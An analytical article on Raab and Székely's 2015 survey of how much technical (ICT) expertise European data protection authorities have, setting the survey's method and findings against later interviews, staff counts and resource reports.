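# Charles Raab and Iván Székely on data protection authorities and information technology

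## What Raab and Székely asked, and how they asked it

*Data protection authorities and information technology*, by Charles Raab and Iván Székely (2017), is an article about how well Europe's privacy regulators understand the technologies they regulate. These regulators, called data protection authorities (DPAs), are independent public bodies that each supervise how organisations use personal data in a country or region. In late 2015 Raab and Székely e-mailed a short questionnaire to 79 DPAs, and 47 eventually replied. Most respondents rated the technical expertise of DPAs in general at 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale, and they tended to rate their own office somewhat higher. Raab and Székely concluded that the expertise available to DPAs was either unsatisfactory or in need of strengthening.

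Raab is a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh. He and Colin Bennett wrote *The Governance of Privacy*, a widely used book on how states protect personal data. Székely is a Hungarian researcher in social informatics who was once chief counsellor to his country's data protection ombudsman. Both thought that scholars had spent decades studying the text of privacy laws and far less time studying the offices that apply them.

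### What a data protection authority does

In their book, Bennett and Raab divide a DPA's work into seven roles. An ombudsman tries to resolve complaints from individuals. An auditor inspects what an organisation does with personal data, and a consultant advises organisations on how to handle it properly. An educator teaches the general public and data controllers, the legal term for organisations that decide why and how personal data are used. A policy adviser comments on bills and government plans. A negotiator works out codes of practice and similar instruments with the parties concerned, and an enforcer issues orders and fines.

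DPAs weight these roles differently, with some focusing mainly on enforcement and others on education. In *Revisiting The Governance of Privacy*, Bennett and Raab (2018) still found the list accurate and reported that DPAs had used it to assess themselves in 2007 and 2008. Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, referred to the same seven functions when he explained Europe's new privacy law to a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca).

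That new law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Section 2, "Competence, tasks and powers", gives every DPA 22 tasks. One of them, in Article 57(1)(i), is to monitor developments that affect data protection, especially in business practices and in "information and communication technologies" (ICT in the survey).

Keeping up with ICT is thus a legal duty, and several other tasks are hard to do without it. For example, a DPA must publish a list of the kinds of data processing that require an impact assessment, which is a study of the risks before the processing begins. Article 58 adds 26 powers, including access to an organisation's premises and data-processing equipment, which is of little use to an inspector who doesn't understand what the equipment does.

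### Two opinions of what the regulators know

Writers in the 1980s thought DPAs had the knowledge they needed. Spiros Simitis, a jurist and the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, wrote in 1983 that the authorities "have the necessary knowledge" to analyse public and private bodies and to follow their handling of information step by step. In his view, they could therefore find what was wrong and propose a remedy. The Canadian scholar David Flaherty wrote in *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Societies* (1989) that each agency had "specialists in various types of information systems and data flows" who could talk on equal terms with the operators of government computers.

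Raab and Székely quote both passages and doubt that they still hold, now that DPAs are far more numerous and the technology has changed so much. The passages were not very strong evidence even when they were written. Simitis was describing his own profession. Flaherty's book covered only West Germany, Sweden, France, Canada and the United States, which had no federal DPA. According to the abstract from NCJRS (1989), a library service of the US Department of Justice, he drew on government documents and interviews with the agencies' leaders and staff. His favourable view therefore came partly from the agencies themselves, as the 2015 answers would.

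Flaherty also distinguished expertise from success. A DPA can understand a database well and still fail to stop its misuse. A year before the book, in *The emergence of surveillance societies in the western world*, Flaherty (1988) saw "some evidence" that the new laws and agencies had produced only "the illusion of data protection", because of the strong pressure for surveillance in the name of efficiency and cost control. One early case also counts against the favourable view of DPAs' expertise. Research in the 1990s by one of the survey's two authors suggested that Britain's Data Protection Registrar could follow developments in ICT only occasionally and to a limited extent, even though a computer scientist headed the office.

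By 2006 the regulators themselves were asking for more technical capacity. That May, Alex Türk, president of the French DPA (the CNIL), warned at a conference in Warsaw that DPAs urgently had to adapt. The CNIL then drafted a joint statement with the UK Information Commissioner and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that Buttarelli later led. The statement, *Communicating Data Protection and Making It More Effective* (EDPS, 2006), became known as the London Initiative, after the city where privacy commissioners from around the world met that November.

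Its drafters named six features of technological change that make regulation harder: acceleration, globalisation, ambivalence, unpredictability, invisibility and irreversibility. By ambivalence they meant that people enjoy the comforts of a technology and notice its dangers late. They argued that the credibility of DPAs would increasingly depend on their "capacity to understand, analyze and anticipate technological development", and they complained that data protection had an excessively "legal" image. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Closing Communiqué* (2006) called on commissioners to reinforce their technological capacities and added that the legal image "must be corrected".

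Raab and Székely write that the conference "adopted" the London Initiative, which slightly overstates its standing. Ten authorities, including the three drafters, backed it in principle beforehand, and the conference "welcomed" it, but the drafters did not frame it as a resolution or ask for formal adoption. Still, it is an unusual document for regulators to endorse, because it amounts to an admission that they had too little of the expertise that Simitis and Flaherty had credited them with.

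By the time of the survey, a harsher opinion had become common. Its holders thought that DPAs understood ICT poorly and regulated less well as a result, and that both the companies they supervised and the activists who wanted stricter rules often knew more than the DPAs did. Raab and Székely acknowledge that a perception of this kind prompted their research, but they did not endorse it. Szekely's (2018) slides for a conference in Zagreb, *Data Protection Authorities and new information technology*, list it under "critical opinions", after the two favourable quotations. David Barnard-Wills had interviewed DPAs on the same subject, and Raab and Székely intended the survey to add numbers to his account.

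### The questionnaire

Raab and Székely kept the questionnaire to 12 questions because they knew how busy the authorities were. Respondents first rated the ICT expertise of DPAs in general and of their own organisation, from 1 (low) to 10 (high). They then answered four questions about staff: how many people worked in regulatory, policy, legal, investigatory or management positions; what proportion of them had expertise in ICT or significant familiarity with it (up to 10%, 11–25%, 26–50% or more than half); whether that proportion was sufficient for the authority's work; and, if not, what caused the shortfall.

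Respondents then chose between developing technical expertise in-house and importing it when needed. Two questions were about the percentage of the authority's investigations that involved ICT in some way (a computerised database or the internet, for example) and the percentage that required specific ICT expertise. The last three were about how the authority kept up with new technologies, whether it thought taking part early in decisions about ICT was more important than waiting until the implications were clear, and which technologies would have the greatest impact on privacy.

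Raab and Székely worded the two opening rating questions differently. They asked about "expertise" in DPAs in general, but about "expertise in, or significant familiarity with, ICT" in the respondent's own organisation. The second standard is easier to meet, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of ratings.

The staff questions are also ambiguous about which staff to count. In the article, Raab and Székely call the people in these positions "non-technical staff", so an authority with a separate department of engineers could truthfully report a low proportion of experts. But the label does not appear in the questionnaire, and a different authority might well have counted an engineer who worked on investigations. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that an authority had no technologists. The questions about investigations do not separate cases that began with a complaint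 from cases that the DPA opened on its own initiative, so the answers cannot show how often technical knowledge led a DPA to look into something that nobody had complained about.

Some authorities asked for anonymity, and Raab and Székely promised it to all. They also capped the highest staff numbers they reported, a technique called topcoding, so that readers could not recognise a large authority by its size. This made sense because the authorities ranged from a one-person office to an organisation of 379 employees. But anonymity also prevents anyone outside the project from comparing an authority's opinion of itself with its record of investigations and decisions, which would have been the obvious way to check the ratings.

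### Who replied

Raab and Székely sent the questionnaire in late September 2015, with a deadline of 30 November. They wrote to the national authorities of the EU, the wider European Economic Area and Switzerland, to sub-national authorities such as those of the German states and the Swiss cantons, and to the EDPS. After several reminders they had 44 replies by January 2016, and three more came in later.

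| Type of authority | Contacted | Replied by January 2016 | Replied in the end | Final response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 32 | 25 | 27 | 84.4% |
| Sub-national | 46 | 19 | 19 | 41.3% |
| EDPS | 1 | 0 | 1 | n/a |
| All | 79 | 44 | 47 | 59.5% |

The final figures for national and sub-national authorities come from Székely. They add up to 46, so the remaining reply must be the EDPS's.

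Only five national authorities are missing, so their coverage is nearly complete. Sub-national authorities made up 58% of the organisations contacted but only 40% of those that replied, and 27 of them never answered. If small offices with few technical staff were also the ones with no time for questionnaires, the survey makes DPAs look better equipped than they were. We can't tell from the published results, because Raab and Székely pooled the two types of authority. They did not claim that the replies were representative, and they used only descriptive statistics, in which a one-person office counts for as much as the largest authority.

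The commissioner, another responsible leader or someone answering on the authority's behalf filled in the form for 22 of the 44 organisations that had replied by January 2016. The article mistakenly describes these 22 as half of the "contacted" organisations, but 79 were contacted, so they were 28%. Communications officers or staff in charge of international affairs filled in nine forms, and people whose position was of some other kind or unknown filled in 11. Only two forms came from someone identified as an IT professional, so most of the ratings of technical expertise probably came from people who were not technical experts.

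### The panel in Brussels

The second, public part of the survey was a panel that Raab and Székely chaired in January 2016 at Computers, Privacy and Data Protection, an annual conference in Brussels that draws about a thousand people from universities, business and government. They built the discussion around the survey's questions and put the results to four specialists: Amandine Jambert of the CNIL, Achim Klabunde of the EDPS, Marit Hansen of the DPA of Schleswig-Holstein in northern Germany, and John Borking, formerly of the Dutch DPA. The audience, which included staff from several DPAs, voted on questions from the moderator, including whether European DPAs had adequate technical expertise and whether data controllers could mislead them about technology.

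The panel gave Raab and Székely a view from outside the questionnaire, and on some points a more critical one, but it was not a second survey. The panellists were commenting on results they had just seen, and they spoke more about DPAs in general than about their own offices. The voters had chosen to attend a session on this subject, and for most of the votes the article describes the majority without giving a count.

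### What self-reported expertise can show

Raab and Székely decided at the outset not to test what DPAs knew. They wrote that the results of a test would have been open to dispute, and that they had neither the capacity nor the mandate to run one. Those are fair reasons, but as a result every figure on expertise in the study is an authority's opinion of itself or of its peers. The scale had no description of what a 4 or an 8 meant, so two authorities with the same skills could give themselves quite different marks.

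Such opinions may err in either direction. The head of a DPA who reports a shortage of experts may be right, or may be arguing for a bigger budget. One who reports that the office has enough expertise may not know what it lacks. Anonymity weakens the motive to exaggerate, since a finance ministry cannot trace an answer to the DPA that gave it, but it does not correct for ignorance. Reports of a shortage therefore probably deserve more trust than reports of competence.

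The survey dates from 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR, so respondents were judging whether their expertise was sufficient for lighter duties than the ones they have had since 2018. Bennett and Raab later cited the study to support a stronger claim, that major legal changes such as the GDPR had revealed shortcomings in DPAs' ability to keep up with technology. A survey of opinions from 2015 cannot establish that claim, though it may be true.

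## What the authorities reported

### Ratings of expertise

Only one authority gave DPAs in general the highest mark for ICT expertise, and none gave the lowest. The marks were usually from 5 to 7. Raab and Székely do not give averages, so it is unclear how much higher respondents marked their own offices.

The gap needs explaining because the respondents were most of the DPAs in Europe. If they had all judged accurately, the average mark for "my office" should have been close to the average mark for "DPAs in general". Two panellists in Brussels attributed the gap to the psychology of institutions, which tend to think they are better placed than others. Raab and Székely add that surveys of individuals often find the same tendency.

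But the respondents may also have been right, if better-equipped offices were more likely to reply. The easier wording of the question about one's own office could also have widened the gap. We cannot separate these explanations using the published results, and all three may have contributed.

The audience in Brussels was harsher. The moderator asked whether the technical expertise of European DPAs was "adequate for the challenges of today and the foreseeable future", and an overwhelming majority voted that it was not. This doesn't strictly contradict the ratings, because an office can deserve a 6 out of 10 and still know too little for its work.

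### Staff who know technology

The answers about staff show how far technical knowledge had spread among lawyers, investigators and managers, not how many IT specialists each authority had. An authority with no engineers could choose the highest band (more than half) if most of its lawyers were familiar with databases, while one with its own engineers could report a low share.

The share of people in these positions who know something about technology did not vary with the size of the authority. Raab and Székely found shares of up to 10%, and shares above half, at both small and large authorities. But the same share gives a larger authority more of these people, so they can specialise. At 25%, an authority with 100 people in these positions has 25 who know something about technology, while an authority with four has only one, who must cover everything from hospital databases to drones.

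No authority in the lowest band thought its share of staff familiar with ICT was sufficient for its work. Above 10% there was no clear pattern. In the 11–25% band about as many authorities were satisfied as dissatisfied, regardless of size, and even some with a share above half wanted more. No share seems to have been enough for every authority, which is plausible if the need depends on the cases an authority handles and on whether it has engineers elsewhere in the building.

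Dissatisfied authorities most often attributed the shortfall to budget limitations, followed by difficulty finding qualified staff. The form probably contributed to this ranking, since these were the only two causes with a box to tick, and respondents had to write in anything else under "other". Some wrote that there was too little time for training, that public-sector salaries for IT staff were too low, or that demand for trained people far exceeded supply.

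The two leading causes overlap, because low pay is both a budget problem and a reason recruitment fails. A different answer was that the authority preferred to hire lawyers. A larger budget would not necessarily help, because such an authority might spend it on more lawyers.

### What investigations required

Most respondents reported that many more of their investigations involved ICT than required specific ICT expertise. The share that involved ICT differed greatly between authorities. This is odd, because the questionnaire gave the use of a computerised database as an example, and few organisations in 2015 kept personal data any other way. Respondents probably interpreted the question differently. One reported that more investigations required ICT expertise than involved ICT, which is impossible. Raab and Székely assume that this respondent misunderstood the question.

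The figures on specific expertise are also hard to interpret because an investigator has to know something about technology to recognise that a case requires such knowledge. Suppose someone complains that a mobile app shares their location without permission. A lawyer might read the privacy policy and close the file, while an engineer would check what data the app sends. The lawyer's office would report that the case needed no special expertise. A low percentage can therefore mean that few cases needed expertise or that the office failed to recognise the ones that did.

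In Brussels the moderator asked the audience a more provocative question, whether data controllers, and service providers in particular, could mislead DPAs about ICT. Most chose "sometimes" over "frequently" or "almost never". One panellist thought that controllers could do so whenever they wanted but rarely did because they feared the risks. Székely later listed this view on his slides among the conclusions of the public discussion, which gives it more weight than it had in the article.

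We can't tell from the vote or the remark how often deception happens. A DPA's staff are badly placed to know, since they don't notice when a controller misleads them successfully. And if controllers are honest because they fear the risks, their honesty depends on the DPA's ability to catch them, which is itself in doubt.

### In-house or outside experts

The great majority of authorities wanted to develop technical expertise in-house, while only five preferred to bring it in from outside when they needed it. The audience agreed with the majority, with only one vote for outside experts.

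Supporters of in-house expertise argued that data protection requires an unusual mix of legal and technical knowledge, which IT professionals best acquire by auditing data controllers. They also wanted experts available every day, including for preliminary audits and to review impact assessments before a new system goes live. One authority, concerned about independence, thought that only experts who represented the DPA itself could guarantee impartiality. The few who preferred outsiders said that external specialists might know more, that case-by-case help was sufficient, or that their office was too small to employ an expert.

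Some authorities wrote that employing IT professionals was cheaper than hiring them from outside, while others wrote that they could not afford to employ them. Both can be right, because a salary is a fixed expense that pays off only if there are enough technical cases to keep the expert busy. A large authority will often have enough cases, but a two-person office will not, so employing IT professionals, though the popular answer, may not have been practical for the smallest DPAs.

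### Acting early

Almost all authorities thought it more important to take part early in decisions about ICT than to wait until the implications were clear.

The authorities' main reason for acting early was influence. A DPA that is consulted while engineers are still designing a system can press for privacy by design, building protection into the system from the start. It can also guide data controllers in time to prevent breaches, and avoid the delay between a problem and the response. Some authorities added that acting early saved manpower.

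The few authorities that preferred to wait cited limited resources or wrote that they had no part in the legislative process. Only one defended waiting on principle, arguing that a DPA should act when the challenge is clear. This was reasonable, since an authority that intervenes early may spend scarce time on products that never reach the market. The survey contains no evidence on which approach works better.

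Raab and Székely then got the impression from the discussion in Brussels that DPAs believe in acting early but in many cases do not do it. They mention this "proaction paradox" only in a footnote and give no figures to support it. It is easy to believe, though, because the question mentioned no drawback to acting early, and the alternative answer described the slowness for which critics already blamed regulators. A DPA also can't take part in a strategic decision if the ministry or company concerned does not tell it about the plans. The near-unanimous vote for early action is therefore good evidence that DPAs wanted to act early, but very weak evidence that they did.

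### How they kept up with technology

Authorities could tick several answers when asked how they kept up with new developments. Conferences and learning sessions came first. More than twenty authorities ticked the second most common answer, "bringing in expertise from outside when necessary". Formal training was also common. Under "other", respondents mentioned reading, learning on the job, informal training in the office, help from companies and universities, exchanges with other DPAs, and research projects.

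It seems odd that outside expertise ranked second among the ways of keeping up with new technologies when only five authorities preferred it to in-house expertise. Raab and Székely conclude that DPAs "clearly distinguished" between investigations, for which they wanted their own experts, and education, for which they were happy to bring in outsiders. The answers give this some support, since the question about keeping up concerned understanding new technologies, while some of the reasons for in-house expertise referred to audits and cases.

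The wording of the questionnaire suggests a simpler explanation. Question 7 was about whether authorities preferred "developing your own technical expertise within the DPA" or importing it when needed, and did not mention investigations. Question 10 was about what authorities did. An office that wants its own engineers but cannot pay for them would choose in-house expertise in question 7 and outside help in question 10, without distinguishing between investigation and education.

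The two questions also differed in that respondents had to choose one answer to question 7 but could give several to question 10. At least 16 authorities must have used outside expertise without saying that they preferred it. Many respondents complained about budgets and recruitment, so some of these authorities probably used it out of necessity. Testing the article's explanation would require data on how often DPAs used outside experts in investigations, and no question covered this.

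### The technologies they named

In the last question, Raab and Székely asked about the technologies with the greatest impact on privacy, and respondents could name as many as they liked. The two researchers expected to hear a lot about big data (the analysis of very large and varied collections of information) and the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). To their surprise, the 43 authorities that answered named 68 different technologies, applications or uses, with 152 mentions in all, or about 3.5 per authority. Raab and Székely saw no consensus in the answers, which Székely later summed up as "everything". They classed 62 of the items as risks and six as solutions.

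This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the list has separate entries for the internet of things, the "Cloud of Things" and "connected things", and for GPS and location-based services. Big data was by far the most common single entry, with 18 mentions. In the original answers, which Székely reproduced on his slides, about 25 of the 43 authorities named big data, the internet of things or both. The expectation was therefore roughly right for more than half of the respondents, although many of them also named other things.

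The counts themselves are unreliable. In the appendix to the accepted manuscript, two of the category totals do not match the entries below them:

| Category | Total in the heading | Sum of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing and use | 37 | 37 |
| Internet of things and "smart" environments | 40 | 30 |
| Mobile communications, tracking and surveillance | 31 | 31 |
| Internet and computing | 9 | 19 |
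| Identity-related | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 7 | 7 |
| Solutions | 12 | 12 |
| All | 146 | 146 |

The two discrepancies cancel out, so both columns total 146, not the 152 given in the text. The appendix also has 71 entries instead of 68.

The errors affect the ranking. The article ranks "smart" technologies first, data processing second and mobile technologies third, but if the appendix entries are right, "smart" technologies fall to third. The appendix gives the internet of things only six mentions, while the slides show that about 14 authorities named it in their original answers. The 6 is probably a misprint for 16, which would bring "smart" technologies to exactly 40 and restore the published order. The 9 for internet and computing is probably a misprint for 19, since about five authorities named cloud computing and about as many named social networks. With both corrections the total becomes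 156. All these numbers are best treated as approximate, and the gap between first and second place is too small to be meaningful.

Some respondents declined to pick a new technology. One expected the greatest impact from whatever people used most, and added that complaints currently had more to do with "broadly used ICT". Another named data controllers' attitude to assessing risks. A panellist broadly agreed, arguing that the real danger came from ordinary tools that seem harmless and that developers build into applications for many people. If that is right, a list of fashionable technologies is a poor guide to where a DPA should look. The remark about complaints also suggests a weakness in relying on them. People complain about products they already use, so a DPA that waits for complaints will learn about new ones late.

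### Artificial intelligence in the answers

"Artificial intelligence" is not an entry in the list, and no authority used the term in its original answer. One respondent named deep learning, a method that uses many-layered networks to learn patterns from large amounts of data, and added that "DPAs are not very familiar with this coming up technology." Another mentioned big data applications with "self-learning algorithms", but the list has no separate entry for these. A few named related subjects, such as robotics, autonomous cars, profiling and scoring.

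The other authorities may have thought about AI without using the term, since the vocabulary was different in 2015. That September, the EDPS's *Towards a new digital ethics* (2015) defined big data as a practice "often using self-learning algorithms", so an authority that wrote "big data" may well have had machine learning partly in mind. Two years later, the UK Information Commissioner's Office observed in *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017) that people often used "big data", "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably.

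But AI was not yet a priority under its own name. The EDPS put big data and the internet of things first in its list of trends and AI at the end, next to the 3D printing of living tissue, among developments with a "longer-term impact". Big data and the internet of things were also already familiar to regulators. At its 2014 meeting in Mauritius, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners had called for people to have access to the criteria behind their profiles (*Resolution Big Data*, 2014) and promised to keep monitoring the internet of things (*Mauritius Declaration*, 2014). The popularity of these two answers a year later may therefore reflect a shared agenda as much as each authority's own study of technology.

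The EDPS changed its advice on how to supervise such systems in eleven months. In November 2015, while the survey was under way, its *Meeting the challenges of big data* (2015) recommended that DPAs should be able to look into the "black box" of big data analytics. In a background paper for the commissioners' 2016 conference, the EDPS (2016) wrote that looking into the black box was "not useful" where machine learning was involved. It said a DPA should instead examine the learning process and the data fed into it, and might even have to build a second model to check whether the first was fair.

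That is far more demanding than reading an organisation's documents or inspecting its database. The EDPS urged DPAs to start discussing AI and asked whether they should create their own pool of AI experts. Raab and Székely's respondents answered just before this discussion began, and the survey's only direct evidence of how well DPAs understood the technology is one remark about deep learning.

### Proposals from the panel

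One panellist in Brussels suggested a centre where DPAs would register their ICT experts and lend them to one another for limited periods. It could be an extension of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which the EU was about to create to coordinate national DPAs. The EDPB later organised staff exchanges and a pool of experts. The idea is attractive for a small authority that needs a biometrics specialist once every three years. But it would not increase the number of experts in Europe, and the authorities with the most experts to lend would have to give up people they probably felt short of themselves.

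Some audience members also supported closer contact with industry. A representative of a large IT company told the panel that DPAs needed to understand business practices as well as technology, and should cooperate with companies to do so. Another audience member offered to explain new technologies to any DPA that asked, and recalled that an earlier invitation from the Dutch authority had been useful to both sides.

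The panellists wanted industry to take part in the discussion but warned DPAs not to let it moderate, because companies have different motives and values. This condition seems sensible but may not be enough. Much of the audience had just voted that controllers can sometimes mislead DPAs about technology, and a DPA that chairs the meeting still needs someone present who can tell when an explanation is wrong.

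Another panellist pointed out that there was no benchmark for ICT expertise. Without one, a DPA has trouble judging even its own knowledge, and comparisons between authorities are open to dispute. This is also a practical problem for the proposed exchange of experts, because whoever ran the centre would have to decide which authorities needed help most based on little more than the authorities' own accounts.

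## What interviews and staff counts add

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. If an authority ticks "conferences" as its way of keeping up with technology, an interviewer can ask who goes and what they do with what they learn. A count of technical staff is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how good the staff are. Researchers have used both methods to study Europe's DPAs, and the results mostly support the survey's more pessimistic answers.

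### Technology foresight before the GDPR

Barnard-Wills (2017), in *The technology foresight activities of European Union data protection authorities*, examined how DPAs try to understand new technologies and anticipate their effects. He used documents and interviews with DPAs from PHAEDRA II, an EU-funded project on cooperation between them. In a blog post about the study, *technology foresight activities of EU data protection authorities* (2016), he reported that foresight varied greatly between authorities. It was often ad hoc, with an interested member of staff looking into a technology because a case had come up. Some larger DPAs had technology teams and a formal foresight programme. Smaller ones in particular told the project that they did not have the resources for much foresight beyond what complaints made necessary, as Raab and Székely note.

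This fills a gap in the survey, where almost every authority favoured acting early but none had to say whether it did. An authority that starts studying a technology when a case arrives is reacting, even if it would prefer to act early. Ad hoc foresight is also easily lost, because the knowledge probably leaves with the person who took an interest.

Barnard-Wills used the examples of drones, the internet of things and big data to explain why foresight is difficult. Staff need to know the field where people will use a technology, understand what it can do, and judge whether it is really different from earlier technology. For example, a DPA has to decide whether a drone is just a flying security camera or something that needs new guidance.

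He also saw substantial benefits in a joint foresight task force, which would pool resources for deeper research and give industry clearer guidance. PHAEDRA II was meant to support cooperation between DPAs, so the study could be expected to favour more of it. But his description of foresight as uneven doesn't depend on that recommendation.

### Seventy interviews in 27 countries

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) carried out a much larger set of interviews for *GDPR in practice* (2024), after the GDPR came into force. Interviewers spoke to DPA staff in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities they talked separately to the head, an official in charge of cooperation, and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions. FRA gives the total as 70 interviews, although the breakdown in its annex adds up to 73. It promised interviewees confidentiality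 and did not check whether their statements were true.

In interviews at two authorities, legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations on their own initiative, while their managers considered resources sufficient. The 2015 survey had one form per authority, often filled in by a leader or someone answering on the authority's behalf. If managers elsewhere were similarly optimistic, the marks authorities gave themselves were too high. Two cases can't establish this, but they show that an authority's "own opinion" may depend on who answers.

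Interviewees from only six member states thought their DPA had enough staff to carry out its mandatory work. In almost ten states, they said there were too few ICT experts. In at least eight, they found it hard to hire people who knew both data protection and ICT, particularly where the DPA had to recruit through general civil service competitions. At eight or more authorities, ICT specialists who expected high salaries left for private companies after the DPA had trained them.

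The survey covered only the current share of staff who knew technology, so it could not capture this turnover. An authority can have the same share every year while beginners keep replacing the staff it has trained. Turnover also weakens the case for developing expertise in-house, which the great majority of authorities preferred in 2015, because the authority pays for the training and the company that hires the trained staff gets much of the benefit. The GDPR increased competition for these staff by requiring many more organisations to appoint a data protection officer. FRA cites an industry estimate from 2019 that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one, and some interviewees blamed this hiring for a "brain drain".

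Interviewees also described how shortages affect daily work. Some authorities could not buy portable forensic equipment for inspections. One answered almost every request for advice on new technology by referring the data controller to EDPB guidelines. Many dealt with complaints first because the GDPR requires a response to each one, and interviewees in several countries said this left less time for own-initiative investigations. One staff member regretted that minor disputes between private individuals kept the authority from examining the most important cases. Hiring more engineers would not solve that problem if they also spent their time on minor complaints.

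### Unprepared, with almost no cases

FRA also asked whether authorities could cope with new technologies such as AI, blockchain, facial recognition and connected vehicles. Most interviewees felt unprepared because they lacked time for research and tests, and IT experts who knew these technologies. Most also said their authority had had almost no concrete cases. The interviews ended in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so they describe DPAs at the start of the boom in generative AI.

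It is hard to know which of these problems caused the other. Staff gain no experience without cases, but an authority without experts may also fail to notice that it has a case, and people rarely complain about an algorithm they don't know exists. DPAs can also learn of problems from data controllers, who must consult them under the GDPR if an impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain. But DPAs told FRA that they received very few such requests, and that controllers' ignorance of the rules was especially striking in the development of AI. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that there are no problems.

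Interviewees who did have experience of AI and other new technologies named four main difficulties. Inspectors depended on data controllers for access, and a company worried about its trade secrets may give little to an inspector it doesn't trust. Controllers outside the EU, such as those in the United States or China, were harder to reach, as were their premises and information. Inspectors also struggled to judge whether a system's use of personal data was proportionate, and whether the system was transparent and its results explainable.

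Technical expertise is necessary for judging explainability. It also helps with access, because a skilled inspector knows what to ask for and can tell when something is missing, but it does not give the inspector access to an office on another continent. Proportionality is partly a legal judgement, though an engineer may be able to say whether the system would have worked with less data.

Some of the uncertainty was in the law itself. One interviewee found it difficult to say whether the GDPR covers an algorithm that was trained on personal data but processes none in use. Hiring computer scientists would not settle that question, so the interviews suggest that DPAs lacked more than expertise on AI, which a survey about expertise could not have shown.

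### What authorities report about their resources

The EDPB regularly asks DPAs whether they have enough money and staff. According to FRA, 24 authorities told the EDPB that they were understaffed in 2022 and 23 in 2023, when 20 also considered their funding insufficient. These answers came after the European Commission had reported in 2020 that DPAs' staff had grown by 42% overall and their budgets by 49%. FRA had found similar shortages in 2010 and 2014, before that growth.

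If regulators still complain of a shortage after a 42% increase in staff, their work may have grown even faster, or they may always want more. The work certainly grew. One DPA told FRA that complaints had risen by 80% in two years. More recently, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, the EDPS received 2,725 complaints in 2025, nearly five times as many as in 2024, and linked the rise to the use of AI-based tools. But most were inadmissible because they concerned companies, national authorities and other bodies that the EDPS does not supervise. The number of complaints therefore exaggerates the increase in serious work, although staff still have to read them all.

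The latest statement, from January 2026, concerns DPAs' supervision of the police and other law enforcement bodies. The EDPB (2026) concluded, from a questionnaire covering January 2022 to August 2025, that financial and human resources in most authorities were "still insufficient". A legal officer filled in Malta's reply, which is in the EDPB's *Report on the application of the LED under Article 62 LED* (2026). The form asked the authority to choose between "sufficient" and "insufficient" for its resources, and between "yes" and "no" on whether it faced challenges with expertise and IT. A total such as "23 authorities" is thus a count of opinions rather than a measurement, and the scale is cruder than the ten points that Raab and Székely offered.

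According to the same form, Malta's authority had three full-time posts for this work, a fifth of its staff, which implies an office of about 15 people. In the period, it opened four investigations of law enforcement bodies because of complaints and none on its own initiative. This could be because the office was short of staff, or because Malta is small and its police cause few problems. The authority received only 18 complaints on the subject in more than three and a half years.

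Authorities also have a reason to report a shortage, because describing their resources is often a way of asking for more. The Commission receives their answers and can put pressure on governments, and the EDPB, which summarises the answers, is made up of DPAs. Isabelle Vereecken, the head of the EDPB's secretariat, was asked in its *Clarity in action* (2026) what advice she would give herself in 2018. She said she should have started with bigger requests for staff. She may well have been right, since the secretariat's workload has kept growing and it had only 47 staff in 2025, including support staff at the EDPS.

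FRA reports that Lithuania's Ministry of Justice carried out a staff audit in 2021 and found that the DPA would need to double its personnel to fulfil its mandate. The Dutch Ministry of Justice commissioned three studies, which confirmed that the country's DPA was in financial difficulty. These two cases are better evidence than a much larger number of complaints from DPAs, because a ministry has little motive to exaggerate a shortage that its own government will have to pay to fix. However, they concern staff and money in general, not technical knowledge.

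### Counting the technologists

The most detailed count of technical staff is now more than six years old. For Brave's *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020), Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner asked DPAs how many employees with a technical background worked on investigations or enforcement, excluding those who ran the office's own computers. They counted 305 posts, including vacancies, in the EU and the UK. Half of the national authorities had five or fewer, and only six had more than ten.

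| Authority | Technical specialists, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Germany, federal and state authorities combined | 101 |
| Spain | 36 |
| France | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| Ireland | 21 |
| Netherlands | 4 |
| Poland | 2 |
| Austria | 0 (used outside consultants) |

Brave makes a web browser that blocks advertising trackers, so it benefits when people worry about tracking. Its report includes a full-page advertisement for the browser. This interest probably influenced the title more than the figures, which came almost entirely from the DPAs themselves. If anything, the definition was generous, because Ryan and Toner also included people in policy, research and certification roles. The British total contains two advisers on secondment and a postdoctoral fellowship in AI.

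Unlike the survey's percentages, the staff count allows comparisons between named authorities. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office had about three times the budget of the French CNIL but fewer technical specialists, who made up only 3% of its staff. Money was therefore not the only constraint. Some authorities evidently chose to spend it on other things, which is consistent with the 2015 respondent's preference for hiring lawyers. Germany's lead is smaller than it looks, because its 101 posts are spread over 17 authorities, an average of about six each.

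Petrlic (2019), a member of the technical staff at one of those German authorities, described its staffing in *The General Data Protection Regulation*. He wrote that the DPA of Baden-Württemberg had one computer scientist and three other employees with technical backgrounds among roughly 60 staff, and that it supervised nearly 400,000 companies. He calculated that its "sole person" with technical expertise was responsible for about 100,000 of them, but that figure is correct only if the companies are divided among all four technical employees. He added that a survey of German DPAs in 2015, the year of Raab and Székely's questionnaire, had found similarly low numbers, and that they had not increased much since.

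Petrlic's article is most useful for showing what a technologist notices. He wrote that more than a year after the GDPR took effect, his authority had not received a single "solid" impact assessment. Most were just lists of security measures, often compiled by data protection officers who did not understand the technology they were assessing. A colleague without his training might have accepted the same documents. He also described a disagreement in which lawyers insisted that the right to erasure extended to backup copies, while deleting one person's data from a backup was technically highly problematic, if possible at all. The article is one employee's account of one authority, and he naturally thought computer scientists important, so we can't judge from it how common such problems were.

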